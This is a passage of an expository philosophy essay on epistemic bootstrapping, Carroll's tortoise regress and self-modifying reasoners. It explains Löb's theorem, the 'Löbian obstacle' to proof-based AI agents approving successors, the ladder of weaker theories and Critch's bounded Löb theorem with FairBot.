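Stewart Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge and argued that it arises for any theory, not just reliabilism, that lets people learn from a source before they know the source is reliable. A theory could forbid this, but that would bring back the problem of the criterion, since Roxanne could check a source only by learning something from that source or another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports James Van Cleve's argument that coherentists do no better, since they can approve the same steps and add only that the premises and the conclusion become justified together.

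Titelbaum thinks Roxanne's mistake is to run what he calls a no-lose investigation. She knows in advance that she will find support for the gauge's reliability if it is reliable, and no evidence against its reliability if it isn't. He compares her to a king who has heard a rumour that his visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The jester's stories all happen to be true, but the king has learned nothing about whether the rumour is right.

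Bayes' theorem supports this diagnosis. Let *p* be Roxanne's probability that the gauge is reliable. Because she takes her belief about the tank from the gauge, her comparison is certain to show a match whether or not the gauge is reliable. Her probability after a match is therefore *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)), which equals *p*, so no number of matches will change it.

David James Barnett thinks the reasoning goes wrong even earlier. On his view, it is illegitimate to appeal to a questionable source on any matter, including its own reliability. That would mean Roxanne isn't entitled to conclude that the tank is full. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013), by Douven and Kelp, opposes a blanket ban on this type of reasoning and argues that fairly modest restrictions are enough to rescue reliabilism.

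### Methods that recommend themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis asked how much self-support matters when someone is choosing how to learn from evidence. For Lewis, an inductive method is a systematic way of setting one's degrees of belief according to evidence. Such a method yields estimates of many quantities, including the accuracy of inductive methods. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate.

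Lewis compared the choice to picking a consumer magazine when the magazines also rank one another. If a reader trusts a magazine that rates a competitor above itself, she ought to take its advice and switch. Immodesty is therefore necessary for what he called "stable trust". It isn't sufficient, because a fortune-teller can ask her crystal ball whether crystal gazing is reliable and get the answer "Yes".

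Lewis then tried the requirement on a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose that things come in *k* kinds, and that *s*ᵢ of the *s* things observed so far belong to kind *i*. The probability that the next thing belongs to kind *i* is then

(*s*ᵢ + *λ*/*k*) / (*s* + *λ*),

where the number *λ* measures how cautiously the method learns. Take mornings on which the ring road is either clear or blocked, so that *k* = 2. After one clear morning, a method with *λ* = 2 gives 2/3 to another clear morning. A very large *λ* gives barely more than 1/2, and *λ* = 0 gives 1, which is complete certainty after a single observation.

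Lewis proved that exactly one value of *λ* is immodest on any given sample, using a measure of accuracy that Carnap had worked with, based on squared errors in estimating how common each kind is. This seemed to solve the problem of choosing a method, except that the immodest value is *λ* = 0 whenever the sample is empty or everything in it is of the same kind. After one clear morning, the only immodest method is the one that treats another clear morning as certain. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable, and he chose to reject the measure of accuracy rather than the requirement of immodesty.

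Stephen Spielman proposed changing the measure to ignore a method's accuracy in circumstances that the evidence has ruled out. He proved that every method in Carnap's family is then immodest on any evidence, so the requirement no longer excludes any of them.

A way of reasoning can easily support itself. For example, a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and measures error by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. She expects an error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 from her own forecast and 0.25 from a colleague's forecast of 0.7, so she prefers her own. But her colleague, using his probability of 0.7, expects an error of 0.21 from his forecast and 0.22 from hers. Each forecast passes its own test, even though at least one of the two people could do better.

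Failing a self-check is more informative than passing it. If a person's method is good, she should take seriously its estimate that a rival is better, and if it is bad, she shouldn't be relying on it. Either way she has a reason for doubt, though she may not know where the fault is, since she could have made a mistake in the check. She can't remove the doubt by using the same method again, just as someone with good reason to distrust her colour vision can't restore her confidence in it by looking at more colours.

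Passing its own test supports a method only if the method could have failed. Titelbaum had to stipulate that Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds fuel every day, so that she can learn nothing from the pattern of readings. Otherwise, she could catch some faults by watching the gauge. If the needle rose while the car stood in a locked garage, she would have good grounds for distrusting it. Alvin Goldman made a similar point about eyesight. Random errors would produce many conflicting beliefs, though systematic errors might produce no conflict at all.

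Suppose Roxanne gives a probability of 0.5 to the gauge being reliable, 0.25 to its moving at random, and 0.25 to its always reading an eighth of a tank too high. For a week the needle sinks smoothly as she drives. A random needle would hardly ever do that, so she nearly rules that possibility out, and her probability that the gauge is reliable rises to about 2/3. Watching longer can't raise it above 2/3, because the needle would sink just as smoothly if the gauge read an eighth of a tank too high.

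### What independent checks add

Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank. Suppose it would agree with the gauge 95 per cent of the time if the gauge were accurate, and 5 per cent of the time if the gauge read high. One agreement would then raise her probability that the gauge is accurate from about 2/3 to about 0.97, which she could never have done just by watching the needle.

Titelbaum complains that philosophers who recommend independent checks say very little about what "independent" means. At a minimum, the second source must be likely to give a different result when the first is wrong. A second dial connected to the same float would not help much, because a fault in the float would make both readings wrong. Running out of fuel with the needle at an eighth of a tank would be an independent check, because Roxanne doesn't need the gauge to notice that the engine has stopped.

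But she reads the dipstick with her eyes, and she needs some reason to think its markings are right. She could test it with a measuring jug, and the jug with a set of scales. Alston argued that people have only so many kinds of source, such as perception, memory and reasoning, so anyone who supports each with another soon comes back to one she has already used. Independent checks therefore make the circle larger without breaking it. A larger circle is still better, because it includes more checks that could have exposed a faulty source.

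Checks can't expose a fault in how someone learns from checks. For example, if the dipstick had agreed with the gauge ten days in a row, Yudkowsky's backward reasoners would expect it to disagree on the eleventh.

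## What changes when an agent can rewrite the reasoning it runs on?

Yudkowsky's backward reasoners simply follow their rule. They didn't adopt it because of an argument, and nobody can argue them out of it. Good rules of inference also take effect when a reasoner follows them, whether or not she has any opinion about them. Believing that a rule is correct is no substitute for following it, a difference Lewis Carroll illustrated in a comic dialogue in 1895.

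In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles tries to make the Tortoise accept a small piece of Euclid:

- **A.** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z.** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that Z follows. Achilles asks it to grant that if A and B are true, Z must be true, and writes this in his notebook as C. The Tortoise grants C and asks why it must now accept Z. Achilles says that Z follows from A, B and C, and the Tortoise has him write that down as D. When he protests that Logic will force it to give in, the Tortoise answers, "Whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down", and has him add E. Months later the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise expects several million more steps.

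All the added lines are true, but they don't help. To get from C to Z, someone has to use modus ponens, the rule that permits the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". The Tortoise keeps turning the rule into another sentence and never uses it. A formal system with no rules would have the same problem. Its axioms could include "0 is even" and "if 0 is even, then 2 is even", and it would still have no proof that 2 is even.

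Philosophers have drawn other morals from the story. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to a collection also called *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that there is still no accepted resolution after more than 120 years of discussion, and that many scholars doubt Carroll had a specific purpose. But the difference between a rule in use and a rule on a list doesn't depend on what Carroll meant.

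### Why a fixed reasoner keeps its conclusions

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already In Motion*, applies the same point to minds. The Tortoise needs what he calls a dynamic, something that happens inside a mind, as opposed to data stored there. Here, the dynamic is that whenever the mind believes X and "if X then Y", it comes to believe Y. A rock has no such dynamic, so nobody can persuade it of anything.

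Action needs a dynamic as well. Yudkowsky invents the word "fuzzle" and imagines a mind that believes pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle. The mind won't act on this belief unless it also sends whatever it labels fuzzle to the part that controls movement. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to act on fuzzle things won't help, because the mind can hold that belief without acting on it too.

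A commenter objected that the Tortoise could repeat the trick by demanding a second dynamic that tells the mind to run the first, then a third, and so on. The reply was that dynamics "do things". This seems right, and a mechanical calculator shows why. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, point out that such a machine follows an algorithm for addition that it doesn't represent anywhere, because its gears simply turn that way. A modern computer stores its programs' rules in memory, but those rules can govern what it does only because other rules, which it doesn't store, are built into its hardware.

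Suppose the warehouse's delivery program runs on a chip that nobody can alter. It reviews its own rules, can't find a justification of modus ponens that doesn't already use modus ponens, and records the rule as "unjustified". When the next order comes in, the program plans the route exactly as before, because the verdict is stored in its memory and can't affect the circuits that draw inferences.

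David Hume thought people were protected in much this way. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (Hume Texts Online), he argued that each time we reassess how far to trust our faculties, our confidence should fall, until there is "a total extinction of belief and evidence". (The argument is doubtful, since reassessment may also show that we were too cautious.) Hume added that nobody, himself included, had ever sincerely held such a sceptical view, because nature has "determin'd us to judge as well as to breathe and feel".

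This protection covers bad rules as well as good ones, so it also lets the backward reasoners continue reasoning as they do. For a reliabilist, the delivery program's failure to defend its rules in the evening doesn't affect what it knows the next morning.

### What a fixed reasoner cannot repair

A reasoner that can't change how it reasons may be unable to correct bad starting assumptions. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, but the reasoner considers only the hypotheses that it is fair and that it lands heads a quarter of the time. It gives each a probability of 0.5, which leaves zero for the truth. Twenty tosses produce 18 heads. Bayes' theorem multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of that sequence under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so the true hypothesis stays at zero.

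| Chance of heads | Probability before | Probability of the sequence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 | about 0.000000000008 | about 0.00001 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | about 0.00000095 | about 0.99999 |
| 9/10 | 0 | about 0.0015 | 0 |

The reasoner is now almost certain that the coin is fair, and it still gives heads a probability of about 0.5 on the next toss. More tosses can't correct this, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A reasoner that had started with a probability of 0.001 for the true hypothesis, and split the rest evenly between the other two, would have reached about 0.76 after the same 20 tosses. Another 20 with the same result would take it to 0.9998.

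A fair coin gives 18 or more heads in 20 tosses only about once in 5,000 attempts. A statistician who saw this would suspect that her list of hypotheses was missing something. The fixed reasoner may be able to calculate the same figure, but it will keep its original list if its procedure has no step for adding a hypothesis.

An agent that can't alter its rules still has to trust itself, at least if it makes plans. At ten o'clock the delivery program relies on a note it stored at eight saying that the customer's street is open, although it no longer has the camera pictures the note was based on. It also relies on its own later choices. Suppose fetching a fridge from the depot costs £20 and delivering it brings in £50. Fetching it is worthwhile only if the program is more than 40 per cent likely to go through with the delivery. This is Demski's point that an agent achieves things over time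 only by cooperating with itself. The program needs to expect its memory to be accurate and its later choices to carry out the plan, but it doesn't need a proof of either.

### When a verdict can change the rules

Yudkowsky extends his toddler example by supposing someone proves that minds which act on fuzzle plans are more fuzzle than minds which don't. He says even this proof won't move the listening mind unless it already has a dynamic that replaces its source code with code it believes to be more fuzzle.

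A self-modifying agent's verdict on its own rules helps determine which rules it runs next, rather than just being stored in memory. Those rules then produce the next verdict, and the cycle repeats. If the delivery program could edit its inference code, the entry "modus ponens: unjustified" might lead it to remove that rule and leave it unable to infer anything further.

People can't change their reasoning so directly, and some philosophers doubt that they can change their basic logic at all. Saul Kripke and Romina Padró call this the adoption problem. Padró imagines Harry, who has never inferred from "all Fs are G" that a particular F is G. Someone gets him to accept the principle that a statement about all things of a kind implies the same about each of them. To apply it to "all vans need fuel", Harry must infer something about this statement from a principle about all such statements,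 which is the kind of inference he doesn't make. So nobody who lacks this way of reasoning can adopt it by accepting the principle, and anyone who already has it doesn't need to.

Devitt and Roberts reply that Harry could learn the new practice by training. A high jumper who wants to learn the Fosbury Flop, in which the jumper goes over the bar backwards, starts with instructions and practises until the movements become automatic. Her belief about how to jump causes her new skill through training, and it is rational for her to train if she thinks the technique is better. Padró excludes training because she wants Harry's acceptance of the principle to be his only reason for the new practice and its only explanation. Devitt and Roberts answer that, by this standard, nobody could learn any skill from instructions.

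Their reply shows that a causal route from belief to practice can be rational. It is less clear that Harry could follow the instructions, since following a general instruction on a particular occasion looks like another case of the step he lacks. *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024) argues that the original problem rests on assumptions one can resist, but that it remains hard to see how anyone could "freely adopt" many basic logical principles. Padró's *What the Tortoise Said to Kripke* (2015) leaves open whether basic inference is a primitive ability that doesn't draw on logical principles.

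A program could avoid Harry's difficulty if its installer already copies approved files into place, because it can then acquire a new rule of inference without first applying that rule. The installer must already be running, but the change may take a second, whereas a person would need months of practice. This speed removes the protection that Hume described, which keeps a student reasoning with her logic for hours after she becomes convinced that it has no foundation.

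### Three axioms and two policies

What happens to a self-modifying agent's knowledge therefore depends on its policy for revising itself. Here is a constructed example. The delivery program has three axioms about which routes take the same time:

1. Every route takes the same time as itself.
2. If one route takes the same time as another, the second takes the same time as the first.
3. If the north road takes the same time as the ring road, and the ring road takes the same time as the bridge, then the north road takes the same time as the bridge, and likewise for any other three routes.

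These axioms are independent, meaning that no two of them prove the third. We can show this by replacing "takes the same time as" with relations that satisfy two of the axioms but break the other. "Takes at least as long as" satisfies axioms 1 and 3 but breaks 2. "Takes within five minutes of the same time as" satisfies 1 and 2 but breaks 3, because small differences add up. "Crosses the river, as does" satisfies 2 and 3 but breaks 1, because a route that stays on one bank doesn't have this relation to itself.

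Suppose the program now adopts a policy of keeping only the axioms that the others prove. It tests each axiom against the other two, finds no proof, and deletes all three. Reviewing them one at a time makes no difference, because each deletion leaves fewer premises from which to prove the rest. Afterwards, even if timings show that the north road matches the ring road and the ring road matches the bridge, the program can't conclude anything about how the north road compares with the bridge. If an engineer restored the axioms from a backup, the next review would delete them again. If the policy had also covered rules of inference, the program could have ended up unable to draw any conclusions, like Yudkowsky's rock.

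The policy doesn't even get rid of falsehoods. If somebody entered the same false axiom twice, each copy would prove the other, and the policy would keep both.

Under the policy "delete only what the evidence counts against", the same program keeps all three axioms because nothing in its records conflicts with them. If careful timings showed that the north road takes as long as the ring road, and the ring road as long as the bridge, but that the north road takes eight minutes longer than the bridge, the program would have a reason to suspect either axiom 3 or its clock.

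Researchers in artificial intelligence have long argued over a milder version of this choice. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) compares two approaches to updating beliefs. On the foundations approach, an agent drops a belief when it loses the last justification for it. On the coherence approach, as the philosopher Gilbert Harman defends it, a person may keep a belief until she has a special reason to give it up. Harman cited experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed things, and often kept a belief after its original evidence had been discredited. Such people would lose a great many beliefs if they dropped every one whose reasons they had forgotten.

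Doyle, who had built a foundations-type program, argued that it could imitate Harman's policy. The program records reasons that hold only while certain other beliefs are absent. If every belief is given the reason "nothing has directly challenged this" when it first arrives, it will stay until a challenge appears. Doyle's program also accepts premises that depend on nothing else. The policy that wiped out the three axioms is much harsher because it allows no such premises, so every belief must have a reason.

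Keeping unchallenged beliefs is a fairly modest policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* distinguishes the claim that holding a belief gives it some positive standing from the claim that conservatism governs whether to keep holding the belief. The delivery program needs only the second, so it can keep its axioms without treating the fact that it has them as evidence that they are true.

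But the modest policy also has a weakness, because the agent uses its present rules to decide what counts as evidence against them. The backward reasoners could adopt the policy and never delete anything.

### How a self-modifying agent can fail

An agent with an unsuitable standard for changing itself can go wrong in at least three ways. One is to discard whatever it can't justify, as the program did with its axioms.

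An agent may also approve only weaker successors. If it insists on proving its successor's reasoning sound, the straightforward way of doing so works only for a successor that can prove less than the agent itself can, because of Löb's theorem. Each replacement may look acceptable because it makes no mistakes that its predecessor would recognise. But after enough replacements, the agent may be unable to prove things that it once used every day.

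An agent can also refuse every change. If the delivery program will install new code only after proving that the code never errs, and can't find such a proof, it keeps the code it has. It is then a fixed reasoner in practice, with all the same drawbacks. An agent that gives the true hypothesis about a coin zero probability might refuse for a different reason. It would calculate that adding the hypothesis would never improve its predictions, so the change would seem like wasted effort. It would need another rule, such as one to search for new hypotheses whenever the data are extremely surprising.

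A self-modifying agent still needs to screen changes, since one that installed any code it was given would soon install something bad. But the power to rewrite doesn't itself destroy knowledge. The delivery program had the same axioms and the same power under both policies, and it lost its axioms under only one. Demski's warning about evaporating knowledge therefore applies to agents that keep a rule only if they can justify it. Other self-modifying agents can keep using an unjustified rule while they look for evidence about how well it works.

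Losing knowledge in this way also differs from losing an argument about whether one has it. If a customer persuaded the baker that her feel for dough wasn't knowledge, because she couldn't explain it, her bread would be as good as ever the next day. But if she could delete skills she couldn't defend, and deleted this one, she could no longer tell when the dough was ready.

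## Why can an agent that requires proof not approve a successor as strong as itself?

The delivery program lost its axioms because its policy required a proof of each one. A milder policy keeps the axioms and requires a proof only before the program acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). According to the post announcing their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they wanted agents that tile by approving the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The most straightforward design can't do this, even if the successor would never make a mistake.

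### An agent that acts only on proof

Suppose the program's goal is that no vehicle ever crosses a bridge too weak to carry it. The program reasons in a formal system T, which includes arithmetic and facts about vehicles, bridges and the program's own code. We assume that T is sound. The program does an action *b* only after it finds a proof in T that the goal will be achieved if it does *b*. If it finds no such proof, it leaves every vehicle parked in the yard, which is safe. T easily proves that a 3-tonne van can cross a bridge that can carry 10 tonnes, so the program sends the van across.

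Now a candidate successor turns up. It uses the same T and follows the same rule, but it finds proofs a thousand times as fast. Installing it is also an action, so the program needs a proof in T that installing it achieves the goal. The program can't foresee which routes the successor will choose, since they depend on orders that haven't arrived and on proofs that the program is too slow to find. It can only argue in general terms:

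1. The successor does *b* only if T proves that *b* achieves the goal.
2. If T proves that *b* achieves the goal, then *b* does achieve the goal.
3. So whatever the successor does achieves the goal.

The successor's code starts an engine only after its proof checker accepts a proof, so T can prove line 1. Line 2 is the claim that T is sound for sentences about which actions achieve the goal. We accept it because we believe everything T proves is true. But the program acts only on proofs in T, so T itself would have to prove line 2.

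T can express line 2, but it can't express the full claim that everything T proves is true, because no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out all and only the true sentences of that language. Alfred Tarski proved this, and *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) sets out the theorem. Logicians work around it by writing a separate soundness statement for each form of sentence, and line 2 is one of these.

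Fallenstein and Soares reached the same requirement from a different design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that they don't fully trust, called the suggester. The suggester proposes an action and a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action.

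The designers can argue that this agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback policy. The agent either takes the fallback action or takes another action that T has proved to be at least as good, and what T proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to apply this argument to a successor of the same design. To do so, it would have to prove in T that what T proves about expected utility is true.

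Fallenstein and Soares accept the objection that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about bridges and the rest of the physical world, but they think it suits reasoning about a successor's source code, especially when an agent wants to be very confident about it. Their agent can be uncertain about its surroundings because its proofs are about expected utilities. It still needs a version of line 2, so the difficulty remains.

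### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic to encode its own proofs and a computer could list its axioms.

We write □P for "T proves P". One instance of soundness is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, where the arrow means "if … then". T proves that 0 is not 1, so if T also proved this instance, it would prove that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

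But the delivery program only has to rely on T's proofs about bridges. Perhaps T could prove those reliable without proving anything about its proofs of 0 = 1. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 rules this out. It applies to every sentence P, whatever the subject:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Gödel's theorem is the case in which P is 0 = 1. If T proved □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

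Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If T could prove the seemingly safe statement "if T proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", then by Löb's theorem T would also prove the hypothesis, even though it is false.

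If T proves P, it also proves □P → P, because a conditional follows from its consequent. By Löb's theorem, these are the only cases in which T proves □P → P, so T can show that its proof of a sentence would be reliable only when it already has such a proof.

### How the proof works

Löb's proof needs three facts about □, which logicians call the provability conditions.

- C1. If T proves P, then T proves □P. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, and T can reproduce any such calculation.
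- C2. T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q. Given a proof of "if P then Q" and a proof of P, one can put them together and add a line that uses modus ponens.
- C3. T proves that if □P, then □□P. This is C1 again, but now as a statement that T itself proves.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Because T can encode its own sentences as numbers, for any P there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. In English, L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P". Gödel used a similar self-referential sentence in his proof.

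Now assume that T proves □P → P. The table shows how T gets from there to P.

| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | L is equivalent to □L → P |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | C1, applied to step 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | C2, applied to step 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | C2 again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | C3 |
| 6 | □L → □P | steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → P | step 6 and the assumption □P → P |
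| 8 | L | step 7 is what L is equivalent to |
| 9 | □L | C1, applied to step 8 |
| 10 | P | steps 7 and 9 |

Steps 1 to 6 work for any sentence P, even a false one. They don't prove P, because step 6 only connects one fact about what T proves with another. The assumption is first used at step 7, where it lets T go from "T proves P" to P. T has then proved the statement that L is equivalent to, so it has proved L, and the remaining steps follow.

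### Why the program cannot use line 2

Let *b* be the action of sending a 40-tonne lorry over a bridge that can carry 10 tonnes, and let P be the sentence "*b* achieves the goal". If T proved line 2 for every action, including *b*, it would prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove P, and the program would have the proof it needs to send the lorry.

T would likewise prove that every other action achieves the goal. But T can also prove from the weights that the lorry is too heavy for the bridge, so it would prove a contradiction. A sound T therefore doesn't prove line 2, and the program can't approve the successor by this argument, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, which would make the fallback policy the worst one available.

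Giving the successor a stronger theory doesn't help. Suppose the successor uses T⁺, which has all of T's axioms and some more, and T can prove this. T⁺ then proves everything T proves. So if T proved that T⁺ is reliable about bridges, T would also prove that T itself is reliable about bridges, and Löb's theorem would apply as before.

A strict version of the rule even prevents the program from approving itself. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code alone as a rewrite that produces an identical agent. To prove that this is safe, the program must show that its future choices will achieve the goal. It will base those choices on proofs in T, so it needs line 2 again. A program that required proof only for changes to its code could keep running its current code.

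The obstacle also affects an earlier proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as a system that can rewrite any part of its own code once its internal proof search has justified the change. Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine can't show that a new Gödel machine with the same theory is consistent.

The agent must also prove that rewriting itself is better than carrying on unchanged. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so an agent that used one might accept any plan, including, by luck, the best one. The agent can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, so it can't rule out that carrying on would lead it to the best plan by luck. It therefore can't prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better.

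### What Löb's theorem does not show

None of this shows that T is unsound or that the program has false beliefs. We assumed that T is sound, so line 2 is true, but T doesn't prove it. A proof of line 2 in T would be a reason for alarm, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including line 2.

The program also has no evidence that the successor is dangerous. The program's designers can see that the successor is safe, because they accept T's soundness without requiring a proof of it in T. They either treat T's soundness as a foundation or support it with reasons from outside T, and the program's rule allows neither. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the obstacle as preventing full certification of a successor. It also holds that such limits constrain repeated self-improvement but do not make it impossible.

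The program could still approve many simpler machines. Suppose a successor weighed each vehicle and let it go only if its weight was within the bridge's limit. T could prove that this successor is safe, assuming the scales and the listed limits are accurate, because the proof would be about comparing two numbers and wouldn't mention T's own proofs. The obstacle arises when a successor may act on any argument that T allows, including arguments its parent has never considered. Much of the value of a more capable successor would come from that freedom.

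### Why predicting the successor does not help

The program also avoids the obstacle if it can work out exactly what the successor will do. Suppose it simulates the successor and finds that the successor's only action will be to send van 3 along the ring road. The simulation also produces the successor's proof that this achieves the goal. The program can check that proof line by line, which gives it a proof in T that sending van 3 achieves the goal. It doesn't need line 2, because it isn't relying on the general claim that such proofs are reliable.

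This works for one action, but a useful successor will take many actions in circumstances that its parent can't foresee. If the successor's choice depended only on which of 30 roads were open, the parent would have to check 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, situations. At a thousand simulations a second, that would take over 12 days. The parent would then have a complete table of safe actions and no longer need the successor. Under the Vingean principle, an agent should do without this kind of prediction.

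T can prove that particular actions achieve the goal, but it can't prove the general statement that its proofs about such actions are reliable. The program needs that statement because it can't check every action one at a time.

### The ladder of weaker theories

The designers could try adding line 2 to T as an axiom. If the new axiom is about the enlarged system, including the axiom itself, then by Löb's theorem the system proves that every action achieves the goal. If the axiom is only about the old system, this problem doesn't arise, but the program can approve only successors that use the old system.

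Repeating this second move produces a sequence of theories. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, together with the program's facts about vehicles, bridges and code. Let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that what T0 proves is true, one for each form of sentence. T2 adds the soundness of T1 in the same way, and T3 adds the soundness of T2. Anyone who accepts that T0 is sound should accept that the others are too, because each adds only truths about the one before it.

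An agent that starts at T3 can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T2, because T3 has an axiom that if T2 proves an action achieves the goal, then the action does. The agent doesn't have to consider the successor's own successors separately, since installing one is an action that the T2 agent will take only if T2 proves that it achieves the goal.

| Theory the agent uses | Strongest theory on the ladder that its successor can use | Rewrites left |
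|---|---|---|
| T3 | T2 | 3 |
| T2 | T1 | 2 |
| T1 | T0 | 1 |
| T0 | none | 0 |

After three rewrites, the agent uses T0. None of T0's axioms state that another theory on the ladder is sound, so the agent can't approve a fourth rewrite in this way. Fallenstein and Soares give the same example with standard set theory as T0 and an agent that starts at T7, which can rewrite itself seven times. The designers could add theories below ordinary arithmetic, since arithmetic can prove that certain fragments of itself are sound, but successors using those theories would be even weaker.

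The agent loses some theorems with each step down. For example, T3 proves that T2 is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem T2 does not. The agent also loses theorems that have nothing to do with consistency, and Goodstein sequences provide an example. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with any exponents in base 2 as well. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps rising for an astronomically large number of steps.

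Every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0. Ordinary arithmetic (T0) can prove this for any particular starting number, but it can't prove the general statement that it holds for all of them. T1 can, because it can show that T0 has a proof for each starting number, and it has T0's soundness as an axiom. If an agent using T1 switches to T0, its successor can't prove the general statement, though it could still prove any single case given enough time.

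The loss of strength might never affect a program that only sends out vans, but the program would eventually run out of rewrites. Starting higher up only delays this. An agent that started at T1,000,000 and rewrote itself once a second would reach T0 in less than 12 days.

Starting above the whole ladder, with a theory that contains the axioms of T0, T1, T2 and so on, would not help either. This theory proves the soundness of every theory on the ladder, so its agent may choose a successor with as high a number as it likes. But whatever number it chooses, it then has only finitely many rewrites left. Logicians can extend the ladder with infinite numbers called ordinals, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. An agent that wants to keep rewriting itself indefinitely needs something other than this ladder.

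### Whether limited computing power changes the result

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real machine can read only proofs that fit in its memory. Suppose the successor accepts only proofs of at most 1,000 characters. Then for any sentence P, T proves that if P has such a proof, P is true. There are only finitely many strings that short, so a proof in T can in principle check them all. If one of them is a proof of P, T proves P, and if none is, T proves that none is.

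A limit on proof length therefore makes approval possible, though the parent may need a very long proof. The crudest method is to list every string within the limit. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of exactly 1,000 characters. Logicians know much shorter proofs of statements like this, but the parent's proof may still be longer than the proofs it shows to be reliable. If so, an agent could approve successors that read shorter proofs than it does, and each successor would have a lower length limit instead of a weaker theory.

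An agent would do better with a single argument that covered every limit at once. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows what goes wrong with that. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof in T of at most *n* characters". Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, such as the setting that controls how long a program searches for proofs, and let *f*(*k*) be a limit on length that a computer can calculate from *k*. Suppose that *f* grows fast enough, and that T proves the following for every *k*:

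□_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*).

Then there is some threshold above which T proves *p*(*k*) for every *k*.

How fast *f* must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when T has to prove that the proof exists. Critch thinks it is reasonable to expect that real theorem provers can keep this growth to a constant factor. In that case, *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the number of digits in *k*. The limit *f*(*k*) = *k* easily does. At *k* = 1,000,000, it allows a million characters, while the base-2 logarithm of *k* is about 20. The proof is much like the one in the table above, except that Critch counts characters at every step. When *k* is large, the limit leaves room for the extra characters.

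Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that sending the 40-tonne lorry over the bridge achieves the goal for a successor with setting *k*. If T had a single proof that such a successor's proofs are reliable at every setting, T would also prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above the threshold. So limiting the length of proofs doesn't make general self-trust safe.

Critch mainly applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a more encouraging result. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Critch considers a program called FairBot, which can read its opponent's code. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects.

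FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself when *k* is large. One would expect both programs to defect, because each proof search seems to depend on the other succeeding first. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, himself included, got the answer wrong at first. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. FairBot's code guarantees that if *p*(*k*) has a short enough proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes *p*(*k*) true. T can prove this from the code. By the bounded theorem, T therefore proves *p*(*k*) when *k* is large, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

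The theorem causes no problem here because finding the proof makes FairBot cooperate. Proving that a lorry can cross a bridge safely does not make the bridge hold, so T cannot show in a similar way that a provably safe crossing is safe.

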